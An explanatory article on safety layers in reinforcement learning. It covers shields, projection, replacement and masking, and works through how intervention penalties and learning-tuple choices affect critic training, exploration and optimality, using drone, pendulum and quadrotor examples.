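# Penalising safety interventions in reinforcement learning: effects on training and performance

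## How a safety layer works inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. On a physical machine, errors can break equipment or hurt people, so engineers sometimes place a safety layer between the program and the machine. The layer checks each action before it takes effect and changes any action that it cannot verify as safe. Researchers also call it a shield, a safety filter, a safeguard or run time assurance. Many designers also add an intervention penalty, which subtracts points from the score whenever the layer changes an action, in the hope that the program will learn to choose safe actions itself.

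### Learning from reward

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts upon is the *environment*. For example, a drone might fly back and forth along a straight line between walls at 0 and 10 metres. Its *state* is its position and velocity, and its *action* is an acceleration between −2 and +2 metres per second squared, held for one second. The drone's task is to read a gauge at the 8.5 metre mark. Its *reward* is 1 point for each second that ends with the drone within 25 centimetres of that mark, and 0 otherwise. Each flight, called an *episode*, lasts 60 seconds, and then the drone starts afresh.

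An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities over actions so that the agent keeps trying variations. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, a sum of rewards in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of one point that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99^15, or about 0.86, at the start.

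Most modern algorithms train a second function, the *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic estimates q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards r + γ·q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. It then changes the policy to make actions with high estimates more likely. Rewards therefore affect the policy largely through the critic, as does any penalty that a designer subtracts from them.

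Algorithms also differ in which actions they can learn from. An *on-policy* algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns only from actions that the current policy chose. An *off-policy* algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from the actions of older policies or from human demonstrations. This difference matters when a safety layer is used, because the layer makes the drone take actions that its policy did not choose.

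### Verifying an action

Checking that the drone is inside the box is easy, but it doesn't ensure that the drone can stay there. Suppose the drone is at 7 metres and moving towards the far wall at 2 metres per second. If it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, after one second it will be at 9.5 metres, still inside the box, but travelling at 3 metres per second. It would then need 2.25 metres to stop under full braking, and the wall is only half a metre away. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a system can satisfy its constraints now and already be unable to avoid breaking them later.

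A safety layer has to account for the later effects of an action as well as the immediate ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the subject by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, gives the example of a 100-litre water tank. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The layer forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and could fill the tank.

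Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the check as a verification function φ. It takes a state and an action and returns one of two values:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the layer has verified the pair (s, a) as safe, and 0 otherwise.

The function typically returns 1 only if it can establish that every state the system might reach by taking action a is safe and has at least one verified action of its own. The second condition makes the guarantee last for the whole episode. If the drone starts in a state with a verified action and takes it, it arrives in another state with a verified action, and so on until the episode ends.

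The value 0 means "not verified", which is weaker than "unsafe". A verifier usually works with a simplified model of the machine and allows for more outcomes than can occur. A *sound* verifier may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one, so the verified actions in any state are a subset of the safe actions.

When the drone is at 7 metres and moving at 2 metres per second in still air, any acceleration from −2 to 0 is truly safe. At 0 the drone can still brake to a halt exactly at the wall. But suppose the designer does not know how still the air is and has the layer keep 1.25 metres in reserve. The layer then verifies only accelerations from −2 to −1, which let the drone stop by 8.75 metres. It rejects a proposal of −0.5, even though the drone could then stop at 9.3 metres, inside the box. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues,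 2025) uses "perfect" only for a filter that changes unsafe actions and no others. The drone's layer is sound, but it is not perfect by that standard because it also changes some safe actions.

Engineers have several ways of computing φ:

- An *invariant set* is a region of states in which some available action always keeps the system inside the region, so the layer only has to check that the proposed action cannot lead out of it.
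- *Reachability analysis* computes which states the system can get to; its Hamilton-Jacobi form works backwards from the violations to find every state that can still avoid them, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.
- A *control barrier function* is a function of the state that is zero or positive throughout a safe region, and the layer admits only actions that do not let its value fall too quickly towards zero.
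- A *predictive filter* plans a short backup route from the proposed action to a small region where safety is certain, and lets the action through if such a route exists.

All of these guarantees depend on a model. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a layer gives no protection against a danger that its model wrongly marks as harmless. Some recent layers replace the model with a neural network that has learned from experience which actions lead to harm. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for a humanoid robot and describes its output as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. Such a layer can accept an unsafe action, so it is not sound in the sense above.

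### One time step

With the layer in place, one second of the drone's flight goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the state, 7 metres and 2 metres per second, and its policy outputs a *proposed action* of +1.
2. The layer evaluates φ for that state and that action. The result is 0.
3. The layer changes the action to one that it can verify, here −1. This is the *executed action*. Because it differs from the proposed action, the step counts as an *intervention*. Had φ returned 1, the proposal would have gone through untouched.
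4. The environment responds to the executed action alone. The drone slows to 1 metre per second and arrives at 8.5 metres, right by the gauge, which earns 1 point.
5. The agent learns. The algorithm stores a *learning tuple*, a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and uses it to update the critic and the policy.

In step 4, the agent earned a point even though it had proposed flying at the wall. Without the layer, the same action would have carried the drone a metre past the gauge and earned nothing. The agent doesn't directly observe the correction unless the designer makes it observable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes this common arrangement as treating the layer as part of the environment, so the agent trains in a world where pushing forward near a wall slows the drone down. In step 5, the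 designer must also decide whether the tuple stores the action the policy chose or the action that produced the result.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort safety layers by how they alter the agent's actions. We can compare these types using the drone at 7 metres, where the verified accelerations range from −2 to −1.

**Replacement** substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the one the agent proposed. One version picks an action at random from the verified set. If the agent proposes +1, it might execute −1.7 one time and −1.2 the next. The other version hands control to a failsafe controller, a simple routine that the designer has already shown to be safe. For the drone, this controller would brake fully (−2) whatever the agent proposed. It needs only one safe action, while random replacement needs the whole verified set at every step. When computing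 the full set takes too long, only the failsafe version is workable.

The choice also affects the reward. Full braking stops the drone at 8 metres, half a metre short of the gauge, so the proposal that earned 1 point in the time step above now earns 0.

**Projection** moves the proposal to the nearest verified action. A proposal of +1 becomes −1, and the *correction size*, the distance between the proposed and the executed action, is 2. Finding the nearest action means solving a small optimisation problem at each step:

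executed action = the action a* that minimises the distance between a* and the proposed action, subject to φ(s, a*) = 1.

Projection works only where the distance between actions is meaningful, as it is for accelerations. A list of unrelated commands may have no sensible measure of distance. Projection also turns a proposal of +2 into the same −1, so different proposals can produce the same action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing.

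With **masking**, the layer works out the verified set before the agent chooses, and the agent picks only from that set. Suppose the drone has five possible accelerations, −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, and its policy gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The mask removes the last three and rescales the probabilities of the other two so that they add up to 1. The drone then brakes at −2 with probability 0.25 and at −1 with probability 0.75. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, and they call a layer that corrects the action after the agent has chosen it post-posed.

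Masking is harder when actions vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues proposed scaling the full range of actions down to the verified range, provided both ranges have the same centre. If the drone hovers in the middle of a smaller box, 4 metres wide, with the same reserve of 1.25 metres, the verified accelerations run from −1 to +1. This is half the width of the full range, so the layer halves every proposed acceleration. It reduces +1.5 to +0.75, but it also reduces +0.5 to +0.25, although +0.5 was already safe.

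The word "intervention" fits masking poorly. When the mask applies to a list of separate actions, the agent never proposes one that needs correcting, but when it squeezes a range of actions, the layer changes nearly every action. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers who penalise masking tie the penalty to how far the mask has shrunk the agent's options or to a safety term in the reward. For replacement and projection, the penalty applies only on steps where the layer overrides the agent's proposal.

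### Penalising an intervention and penalising a violation

Penalising harm itself is an older practice in reinforcement learning than penalising interventions, and the two are easy to confuse. A *violation* is an event in the environment, such as the drone leaving the box. The penalty for a violation can be fixed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained its comparison agents without a safety layer and subtracted a set amount, either 1 or 1,000, whenever the next state fell outside the safe set. The penalty can also scale with the harm. Zhang and colleagues write the penalised reward as r − β·max(h, 0), where h measures how badly the state breaks the rule and β is a weight. With β = 10, a drone 0.4 metres beyond the wall would lose 4 points.

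A related approach leaves the reward unchanged and has the agent maximise its return while keeping the expected total cost of violations below a limit. Oh and colleagues object that this limit still permits an occasional catastrophe, because it constrains only the average.

An intervention penalty depends on what the agent proposed, whether or not any harm followed. Three proposals from the drone at 7 metres show how far the penalty can diverge from harm.

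| Proposed acceleration | Could the drone still stay in the box without the layer? | Does the layer intervene? | Does a violation occur with the layer on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | No | Yes | No |
| −0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −1.5 | Yes | No | No |

While a sound safety layer is on, the agent never commits a violation, so a violation penalty gives it no training signal. An intervention penalty does, but it depends on whether the layer can verify an action as safe, not on whether the action is actually dangerous. The agent is penalised for choosing −0.5 even though that action is harmless. A more cautious verifier leads to penalties for a larger number of harmless actions.

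The penalty affects the policy through the critic. Suppose the critic estimates the value of what follows the intervention at 20. The drone earned 1 point, so with γ = 0.99 the target for the critic's estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. Subtracting an intervention penalty of 1 lowers the target to 19.8. If the learning tuple holds the proposed action, the critic gradually lowers its estimate for +1 in that state, and the policy shifts towards other accelerations. The penalty is a training device and not part of the task, so a fair measure of how well the drone reads its gauge is the *task return*, the total reward over an episode excluding the intervention penalty.

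Changing the reward is risky because it can change which behaviour is best. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. For the drone, a heavy enough penalty may make staying away from its gauge the best policy. The gauge is 25 centimetres from the point where the layer requires the drone to be able to stop, so flying there makes interventions more likely.

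When a safety layer overrides an action, the designer can either penalise the agent for proposing it or credit the proposed action with the reward that the safe substitute earned. Alshiekh and colleagues offered both options in early work on shielding. Five years later, Krasowski and colleagues reported that penalising each intervention improved training in their simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks.

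## Why overriding actions distorts learning

When a safety layer overrides an action, the agent proposes one action and experiences the result of another. If the learning tuple holds the proposed action and the designer subtracts no penalty, the point the drone earned at its gauge counts in favour of +1, even though the layer executed −1. The critic learns the value of proposing +1 with the layer in place, which can differ considerably from the value of executing +1.

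### How replacement changes the decision problem

Researchers describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. An agent that trains behind a replacement layer faces a different process from the one the designer specified. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the difference for discrete actions and a layer that picks the substitute action uniformly at random. Krasowski and colleagues extended the result to continuous actions and any rule for picking the substitute.

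Let ρ(b | s) be the probability that the layer picks the verified action b as its substitute in state s. If the layer verifies a proposal, its reward and transitions stay as they were. If the layer rejects the proposal a, both become averages over the substitutes:

new reward for (s, a) = Σ ρ(b | s) · r(s, b)

new probability of reaching s′ from (s, a) = Σ ρ(b | s) · T(s, b, s′)

The sums run over all verified actions b and become integrals for continuous actions. The rejected action a does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation, so all rejected actions in a given state have the same expected reward and the same distribution over next states, whether they were slightly too fast or extremely dangerous.

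In a state with three actions, suppose the safety layer verifies A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 0. When the agent chooses C, the layer rejects it and executes A or B with equal probability. C then earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so the agent ranks it above the safe action B. The ranking would be the same even if executing C would cause a crash.

Overriding actions can temporarily push the agent towards unsafe proposals. Many algorithms raise the probability of actions that earn more than the policy's current average reward. The difference between the two is the action's *advantage*. Suppose A, B and the unsafe action C earn average rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the policy proposes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The policy's average reward is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3, so C has an advantage of 0.2 and the agent starts to propose it more often. A has a larger advantage,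 0.7, and if the agent keeps trying A, the policy's average reward eventually passes 0.5 and C's advantage turns negative. This correction may take time because C earns 1 on some tries and 0 on others, so the critic needs many tries to estimate C's average reward accurately.

How attractive an unsafe proposal looks to the agent depends on which action the safety layer substitutes for it. If the layer always replaced C with A, the agent would have no reason to prefer A to C, and if it always replaced C with B, C would look as bad as B. The same applies to the drone at 7 metres, where verified accelerations from −1.5 to −1 bring it within 25 centimetres of the gauge and those below −1.5 leave it short. A layer that picks evenly from the verified range therefore gives every rejected proposal an average of 0.5 points for that second, while a failsafe controller that brakes fully gives every rejected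 proposal 0. An acceleration of −0.6, which is safe but unverified, would have earned the full point if executed, but under either method it earns the same as accelerating towards the wall at +2.

### Action aliasing under projection

Projection executes the verified action nearest to the proposal, so the result still depends partly on the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues identified which proposals become indistinguishable when the verified set is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Convexity ensures that each proposal has only one nearest verified action.

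At any point on the boundary of the verified set, the directions that lead straight out of the set form the *normal cone*. Projection sends every rejected proposal that lies along one of these directions back to that point. All those proposals therefore share the same executed action, reward and next-state probabilities, which is the general form of action aliasing.

Suppose a machine has two motors and the layer verifies any pair of settings between 0 and 1. The proposals (1.5, 0.2) and (3, 0.2) both become (1, 0.2), so the agent cannot tell how far it overshot with the first motor. It can still learn about the second motor, because (1.5, 0.6) becomes (1, 0.6). When both settings are out of range, it loses this information about both motors, because (1.5, 1.2) and (2, 3) both become (1, 1).

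We can work out the effect on learning by hand for a single action. Suppose the policy proposes u, the layer executes min(u, 1), and the reward is −(executed action − 0.5)². The best action is 0.5, well inside the verified range. Each episode lasts one step, so the critic only has to learn the reward.

| Proposed action u | Executed action | Reward | Slope of the reward at u, with the layer | Slope at u, without the layer |
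|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −5 |

Some algorithms train a *deterministic* policy, which always outputs the same action in a given state. They improve it by following the critic's slope at the action the policy proposes. At 0.9 the slope is −0.8, so the algorithm lowers the action. At 1.2 or 3 the reward is −0.25 and small changes to the action don't affect it, so the slope is zero and the policy doesn't change. Without the layer, the slope would be steeper the further the proposed action was from 0.5.

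Markgraf and colleagues prove that this happens in general and call it the *flat-lining critic*. Write the value that the critic estimates as follows:

q(s, u) = expected value of r + γ·v(s′)

Here v(s′) is the agent's expected return from s′ onwards. Proposals that lead to the same executed action give the same distribution of r and s′, so q is the same for all of them. A critic that has learned q perfectly is therefore constant in every direction that leads straight out of the verified set. The advantage is also constant in these directions, so the result applies to algorithms that train randomised policies too.

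Replacement also flattens the critic, because its averages do not depend on which action the layer rejected. The critic's values are continuous at the edge of the verified set under projection, but they can jump there under replacement. This happens for the drone, where an action of −1 earns 1 point and anything slightly above it earns 0.5 or 0, depending on the layer.

Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a trained network, using a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on randomly chosen actions, then updated a deterministic policy 50 times to follow the critic. Without a safety layer, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With projection, the policy's proposed actions never entered the verified set, and the actions executed after projection were still worse than the best one.

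The flat region does less harm when the best safe action lies on the boundary. If the reward in the worked example were −(executed action − 1.5)², the best action the layer allows would be 1, and the layer would change every proposal above 1 to 1. Markgraf and colleagues found this pattern in a second example, in which a simulated robot had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal. The policy settled on an unsafe proposal directly outward from the best safe action, and projection turned the proposal into that safe action. The robot loses no reward this way while the layer is on, but the layer has to intervene every time.

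### Differentiating through the layer

So far, the safety layer has been part of the environment, and the critic has scored proposed actions. A designer can instead make the layer the last stage of the policy. The critic then scores only executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the layer to calculate how a change in the policy's parameters would alter the executed action. This requires a differentiable layer, which projection can usually provide.

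The change moves the problem to another part of the calculation. In the worked example, the critic now has a useful slope. At the executed action of 1 the slope is −1, which correctly points down towards 0.5. But the algorithm must multiply it by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal, and above 1 this rate is zero:

slope for the proposal = 0 × (−1) = 0

With several actions, the rate of change is a matrix, the *Jacobian*. Its *rank* is the number of independent directions in which the executed action can still move. In the two-motor example, the rank is 2 inside the verified set, 1 beyond a side (where only the second motor's setting still responds), and 0 beyond a corner.

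Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the general form. The gradient of the projected policy equals the gradient of the original policy multiplied by a matrix M:

M = N (Nᵀ H N)⁻¹ Nᵀ

The columns of N are directions along the boundary at the executed action, and H accounts for the boundary's curvature. If the boundary is flat, H drops out and M = N Nᵀ, which keeps the part of a change in the proposal that runs along the boundary and removes the rest. A curved boundary also shrinks the part that remains. For example, if the verified set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal lies 2 units from the centre, a small sideways change in the proposal moves the executed action only half as far.

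An algorithm that leaves M out generally follows a biased gradient. In the worked example, it would apply the slope of −1 directly to the proposal, which happens to move the proposal in the right direction. But a policy network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that cannot change the executed action in one state can still worsen it in another.

In *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) call the loss of slope the *zero-gradient problem*. In their simplest case, a network's output must not be negative. Projection sets every negative output to 0, so when the output is negative, small changes to the parameters have no effect on the executed action. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when an untrained network is likely to propose actions far outside the permitted set and the agent wastes most of its samples.

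With exact critics, the two arrangements would lose the same information. A proposed action has the same value as the action the layer executes, so differentiating either value with respect to the proposal gives the same slope. The arrangements differ in practice because the critic is a learned approximation, while the layer's Jacobian is exact, including its zeros.

Randomised policies need a different calculation. Their algorithms usually sample an action, measure how well it does, and adjust its log-probability. Projection makes the probability of the executed action hard to handle because it maps whole regions of proposed actions to single boundary points. Gros and colleagues proved that the algorithm can instead use the log-probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed action, and that the resulting gradient is unbiased. Their proof first replaces the projection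 with a smooth approximation that maps different nearby proposals to different executed actions. The change-of-variables formula then relates the probabilities of the proposed and executed actions through a factor that does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient. The result follows by letting the approximation approach the true projection.

Some of these algorithms learn only the value of each state and estimate advantages from the rewards and states that follow. Markgraf and colleagues prove that these algorithms make the same updates at every step whether the layer belongs to the environment or to the policy, provided the starting parameters and settings are the same.

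### Why noise can soften the problem

The true values are flat beyond the verified range, but a neural network only approximates them. In the worked example, the true curve falls from 0 at u = 0.5 to −0.25 at u = 1 and then abruptly levels off. If a network fits a smooth curve through this corner, the curve may keep falling slightly beyond 1. This small downward slope would push a proposal of 1.1 back into the verified range. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that approximation errors can help in this way. The help is unreliable, since an error can also tilt the curve the other way and push the proposal further out.

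Random exploration can help because it samples actions on both sides of the limit. Suppose a policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5. About a third of them fall below 1, and most of those earn more than −0.25, so the algorithm learns to lower the mean. If the mean is 3, only about one proposal in 30,000 falls below 1. The agent then has almost nothing to learn from, and even less if its exploration narrows during training.

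Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements without a penalty in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in position, moving a point robot past obstacles to a goal (the "seeker" task), and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, and A2C, which trains a randomised one and learns only state values. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over seven training runs, each tested on ten random seeds. Returns closer to zero are better.

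| Task | TD3, layer in the environment | TD3, layer in the policy | A2C, either arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 ± 7.2 | −10.5 ± 7.4 | −177.1 ± 31.3 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 ± 6.8 | −66.3 ± 16.8 | −66.1 ± 20.1 |
| Seeker | −34.2 ± 20.1 | −51.3 ± 23.0 | −19.5 ± 19.9 |
| Building energy | −16.1 ± 8.8 | −26.5 ± 19.3 | −14.1 ± 7.9 |

For TD3, putting the layer in the policy gave clearly lower average returns in three of the tasks, and several of those training runs failed to converge. The differences in the pendulum results were much smaller than their spread. Differentiating through the layer also made 10,000 training steps take 3.6 to 12 times as long.

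Markgraf and colleagues conclude that a flat critic hinders learning only if the critic is perfect, whereas a Jacobian that has lost rank always affects the updates. The comparison between the two TD3 columns supports the view that losing rank is worse, but the claim that an imperfect critic avoids the problem seems too strong. On the quadrotor task, where the best action is often safe, TD3 with the layer in the environment still averaged 194 interventions at test time, so a learned critic had not brought the agent's proposals back into the verified set. Differentiating through the layer raised the average only to about 200.

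A2C, which uses a randomised policy, also had trouble on the pendulum task. It averaged 170 interventions and earned far less reward than TD3, which needed almost none. The two algorithms differ in many ways, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of aliasing. A cleaner test is to keep the algorithm fixed and add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which restores the reward slope that overriding removes.

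### Effects on exploration

Overriding actions also changes which actions the agent experiences. Suppose an untrained drone policy at 7 metres proposes accelerations spread evenly from −2 to +2. The layer verifies only those from −2 to −1, so it rejects three quarters of the proposals. The type of layer then determines what the drone does and how much reward it receives in that second.

| Type of layer | Executed accelerations | Average reward |
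|---|---|---|
| Projection | 75% exactly −1, the rest spread evenly from −2 to −1 | 0.875 |
| Failsafe controller that brakes fully | 75% exactly −2, the rest spread evenly from −2 to −1 | 0.125 |
| Random replacement | All spread evenly from −2 to −1 | 0.5 |

Krasowski and colleagues describe these patterns in general terms. Projection makes the agent execute actions on the boundary of the verified set far more often than actions in the interior. A failsafe controller makes it execute the one fallback action far more often than others. Random replacement swaps each rejected action for one drawn uniformly from the verified set, so the agent explores more widely but has more trouble exploiting what it has learned.

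Projection helps the drone here by chance, because the boundary action takes it straight to the gauge. If the gauge were at 8 metres, the failsafe controller would help it by chance instead. In either case, the agent experiences one action often and its alternatives much less. An agent that mostly experiences full braking may take a long time to find that braking at −1.2 would have earned a point.

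The mismatch may be a particular problem for on-policy algorithms, because a projection or replacement layer gives the executed actions a different distribution from the one the policy produced. Hunt and colleagues raise the same concern about an alternative in which the layer redraws a rejected action from the policy's probabilities, rescaled to cover only the safe actions. The agent did not learn that rescaled distribution, so sampling from it may interfere with training.

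When masking scales the full range of actions down to the verified range, each proposal leads to a different executed action. Evenly spread proposals stay evenly spread after scaling, so they don't pile up on the same action.

### The best attainable result stays the same

None of these distortions lowers the highest return the agent could achieve with verified actions. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for projection by showing that the optimal value is the same whether the layer is in the environment or in the policy, for every state in which the layer can verify at least one action.

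The proof uses the fact that, in both arrangements, the policy proposes an action, the layer turns it into an executed action, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. The arrangements differ only in whether the layer counts as part of the environment or part of the policy, so a policy earns the same return either way. If some safe policy could do better than the best agent that trains with the layer in its environment, that agent could propose the same safe actions, which the layer would let through unchanged. It would then earn the higher return too, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the best.

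Hunt and colleagues prove a similar result for random replacement. If an algorithm converges to the best policy in the environment it trains in, then training it behind the layer leads to the best safe policy. Any policy behind the layer behaves like some safe policy in the original environment and earns the same reward. In the example with A, B and C, proposing the unsafe action C earns an average of what A and B earn, so it cannot earn more than the better of the two. Oh and colleagues also prove an optimality theorem for safety filters.

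These theorems concern the best policy that exists, which an algorithm may never find. Markgraf and colleagues note that training rarely reaches an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous. The theorems also take the verified set as given, so even the best policy misses any reward lost when a cautious layer rejects safe actions. More than one policy can also be optimal. If −1 is the drone's best verified acceleration, projection makes the proposals −1, +1 and +2 equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose −1, the one that needs no correction.

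The guarantee also depends on the agent taking the layer into account. Gros and colleagues show that projection can lose optimality in Q-learning, a method that picks whichever action the critic scores highest. Suppose two heaters should supply a total of 2 kilowatts, and the reward is −10 × (total − 2)² − (second heater's output)². An agent that learned this without a layer would run the first heater at 2 and leave the second off. If a layer is then added that caps the first heater at 1, projection lowers that heater's output to 1 and leaves the second off, for a reward of −10. Running the second heater at 0.9 as well would have earned −0.91. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the highest-scoring action among the verified ones from the start, which would turn on the second heater if the critic is accurate there.

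## What to record after an intervention

After an intervention, the learning algorithm has two actions, one proposed and one executed, but only one outcome. The drone at 7 metres proposed +1, the safety layer executed −1, and the drone arrived at 8.5 metres and earned 1 point. The designer has to decide which action to credit with that point, and whether to subtract an intervention penalty first.

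### Four learning tuples

Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of filling in the learning tuple. The table shows each one for the drone with a penalty of 1. As before, the critic's estimate of the value of what follows is 20 and γ is 0.99. The state and next state are the same in every row.

| Learning tuple | Stored action | Stored reward | Target for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: proposed action, plain reward | +1 | 1 | 20.8 for +1 |
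| Penalty: proposed action, penalised reward | +1 | 0 | 19.8 for +1 |
| Executed action, plain reward | −1 | 1 | 20.8 for −1 |
| Both: the penalty tuple and the executed-action tuple | +1 and −1 | 0 and 1 | 19.8 for +1, 20.8 for −1 |

The naive tuple credits +1 with a result that braking produced. The penalty tuple does the same but lowers the credit. The executed-action tuple credits −1, the action that produced the result, but provides no information about +1. Storing both the penalty and executed-action tuples lets the critic learn from a single visit to the state that −1 is better than +1 by exactly the size of the penalty. With the penalty tuple alone, the critic learns about −1 only when the agent proposes −1 itself.

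When the layer lets a proposal through, the two actions are the same and there is no penalty, so all four options store the same tuple. The choice therefore matters most when the layer intervenes often.

### What early work did

The choice of what to record after an intervention goes back to Alshiekh and colleagues. Their agent always updated its estimate for the executed action. For the rejected action, the designer could use either a penalty or the reward from the action that replaced it.

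Punishing the rejected action means storing both tuples. Crediting the rejected action combines the naive and executed-action tuples, which is not one of the four options. In the drone example, both +1 and −1 would then have a target of 20.8, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues accepted this because the layer always replaces the unsafe action with a safe one. They also warned that punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the layer has to stay on whether the rejected action is punished or credited.

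Their agent could also submit a ranked list of actions. The layer executed the highest-ranked safe action, or chose another if every action on the list was unsafe. A list of three unsafe actions gave the agent four updates from one step, one for each rejected action and one for the action executed instead.

The paper that introduced these options tested them with a robot that had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a set order, and its results for the penalty were mixed. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path, while the others settled on worse ones. But in a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, an agent that ranked three actions and received a penalty reached the maximum reward.

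Later researchers didn't settle on one option. Krasowski and colleagues searched two databases, found 620 papers, and identified 47 that give hard safety guarantees during learning. Excluding their own study, they list the learning tuple for 20 general methods, but not for papers about a single application.

| Type of layer | Naive | Penalty | Executed action | Other or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
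| Replacement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Projection | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Masking | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The naive tuple was the most common choice, used eight times, while the penalty was used six times. Half of the projection methods used a penalty. No method is listed as storing both, because Krasowski and colleagues classify Alshiekh and colleagues' method by its executed-action update.

### Why the algorithm matters

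An off-policy algorithm can learn from the executed action because the critic's target, r + γ·q(s′, a′), doesn't depend on whether the stored action came from the policy or the safety layer. Braking at −1 from 7 metres takes the drone to 8.5 metres in either case, so the executed-action tuple accurately records how the environment behaves.

The algorithm usually takes the next action, a′, from the policy, which may propose an action the layer would reject. At 8.5 metres and 1 metre per second, for example, the drone's layer verifies only full braking (−2). If the policy proposes 0, the target depends on the critic's estimate for 0, an action that no executed-action tuple from that state can contain. The designer can avoid this by passing the proposal through the layer first and using the estimate for −2. Krasowski and colleagues do something similar when they combine masking with DQN, an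 off-policy algorithm for discrete actions. Their target uses the highest estimate among the verified actions in the next state.

The critic also has to extrapolate the value of rejected proposals in the current state, because tuples that store the executed action contain no data on them. Like the approximation errors described earlier, these extrapolated values can push a proposal back into the verified range or further out of it.

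An on-policy algorithm has a more basic problem, because it estimates how to improve the policy by averaging over actions that the policy chose, and the executed actions have different frequencies. In the earlier state, for example, A earns 1, B earns 0, and the layer replaces the unsafe C with A or B at random. The policy proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the layer executes A and B with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7.

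Suppose the policy scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. The correct change to each score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. The table compares this with the change the algorithm would make if it recorded executed actions as the policy's own choices.

| Action | Naive tuple | Penalty tuple, penalty of 1 | Executed-action tuple |
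|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| B | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| C (unsafe) | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |

The naive tuple gives the correct gradient for an agent acting through the layer, including the temporary push towards C. The penalty reverses that push. The executed-action tuple makes the changes to A's and B's scores too large and, on average, doesn't change C's score, however often the agent proposes C.

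With continuous actions, the error grows with the distance between the executed action and the policy's usual choices. Suppose the drone's policy at 7 metres draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. If it proposes −0.5, projection executes −1, while random replacement might execute −1.8. The policy's probability density is about 18 times as high at −1 as at −1.8. For the same advantage, storing −1.8 would shift the mean 2.6 times as far as storing −1.

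The direction of this shift depends on whether the executed action did better or worse than expected. Accelerating at −1.8 leaves the drone at 8.1 metres, short of the gauge, so the action earns no reward and probably has a negative advantage. The algorithm then moves the mean away from −1.8, towards the wall. A poor result from a safe substitute can therefore make the agent's next proposals less safe.

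### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four options on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent balances an inverted pendulum by applying a torque. In the second, it keeps a quadrotor near a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, and its six state variables are two position coordinates, two velocity components, tilt and rate of tilt.

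The experiments used five algorithm variants: TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with either continuous or discrete actions. Each configuration had ten training runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor. The penalty for each intervention was constant. All the layers used the same set of safe states, so differences in the verifier can't explain the results.

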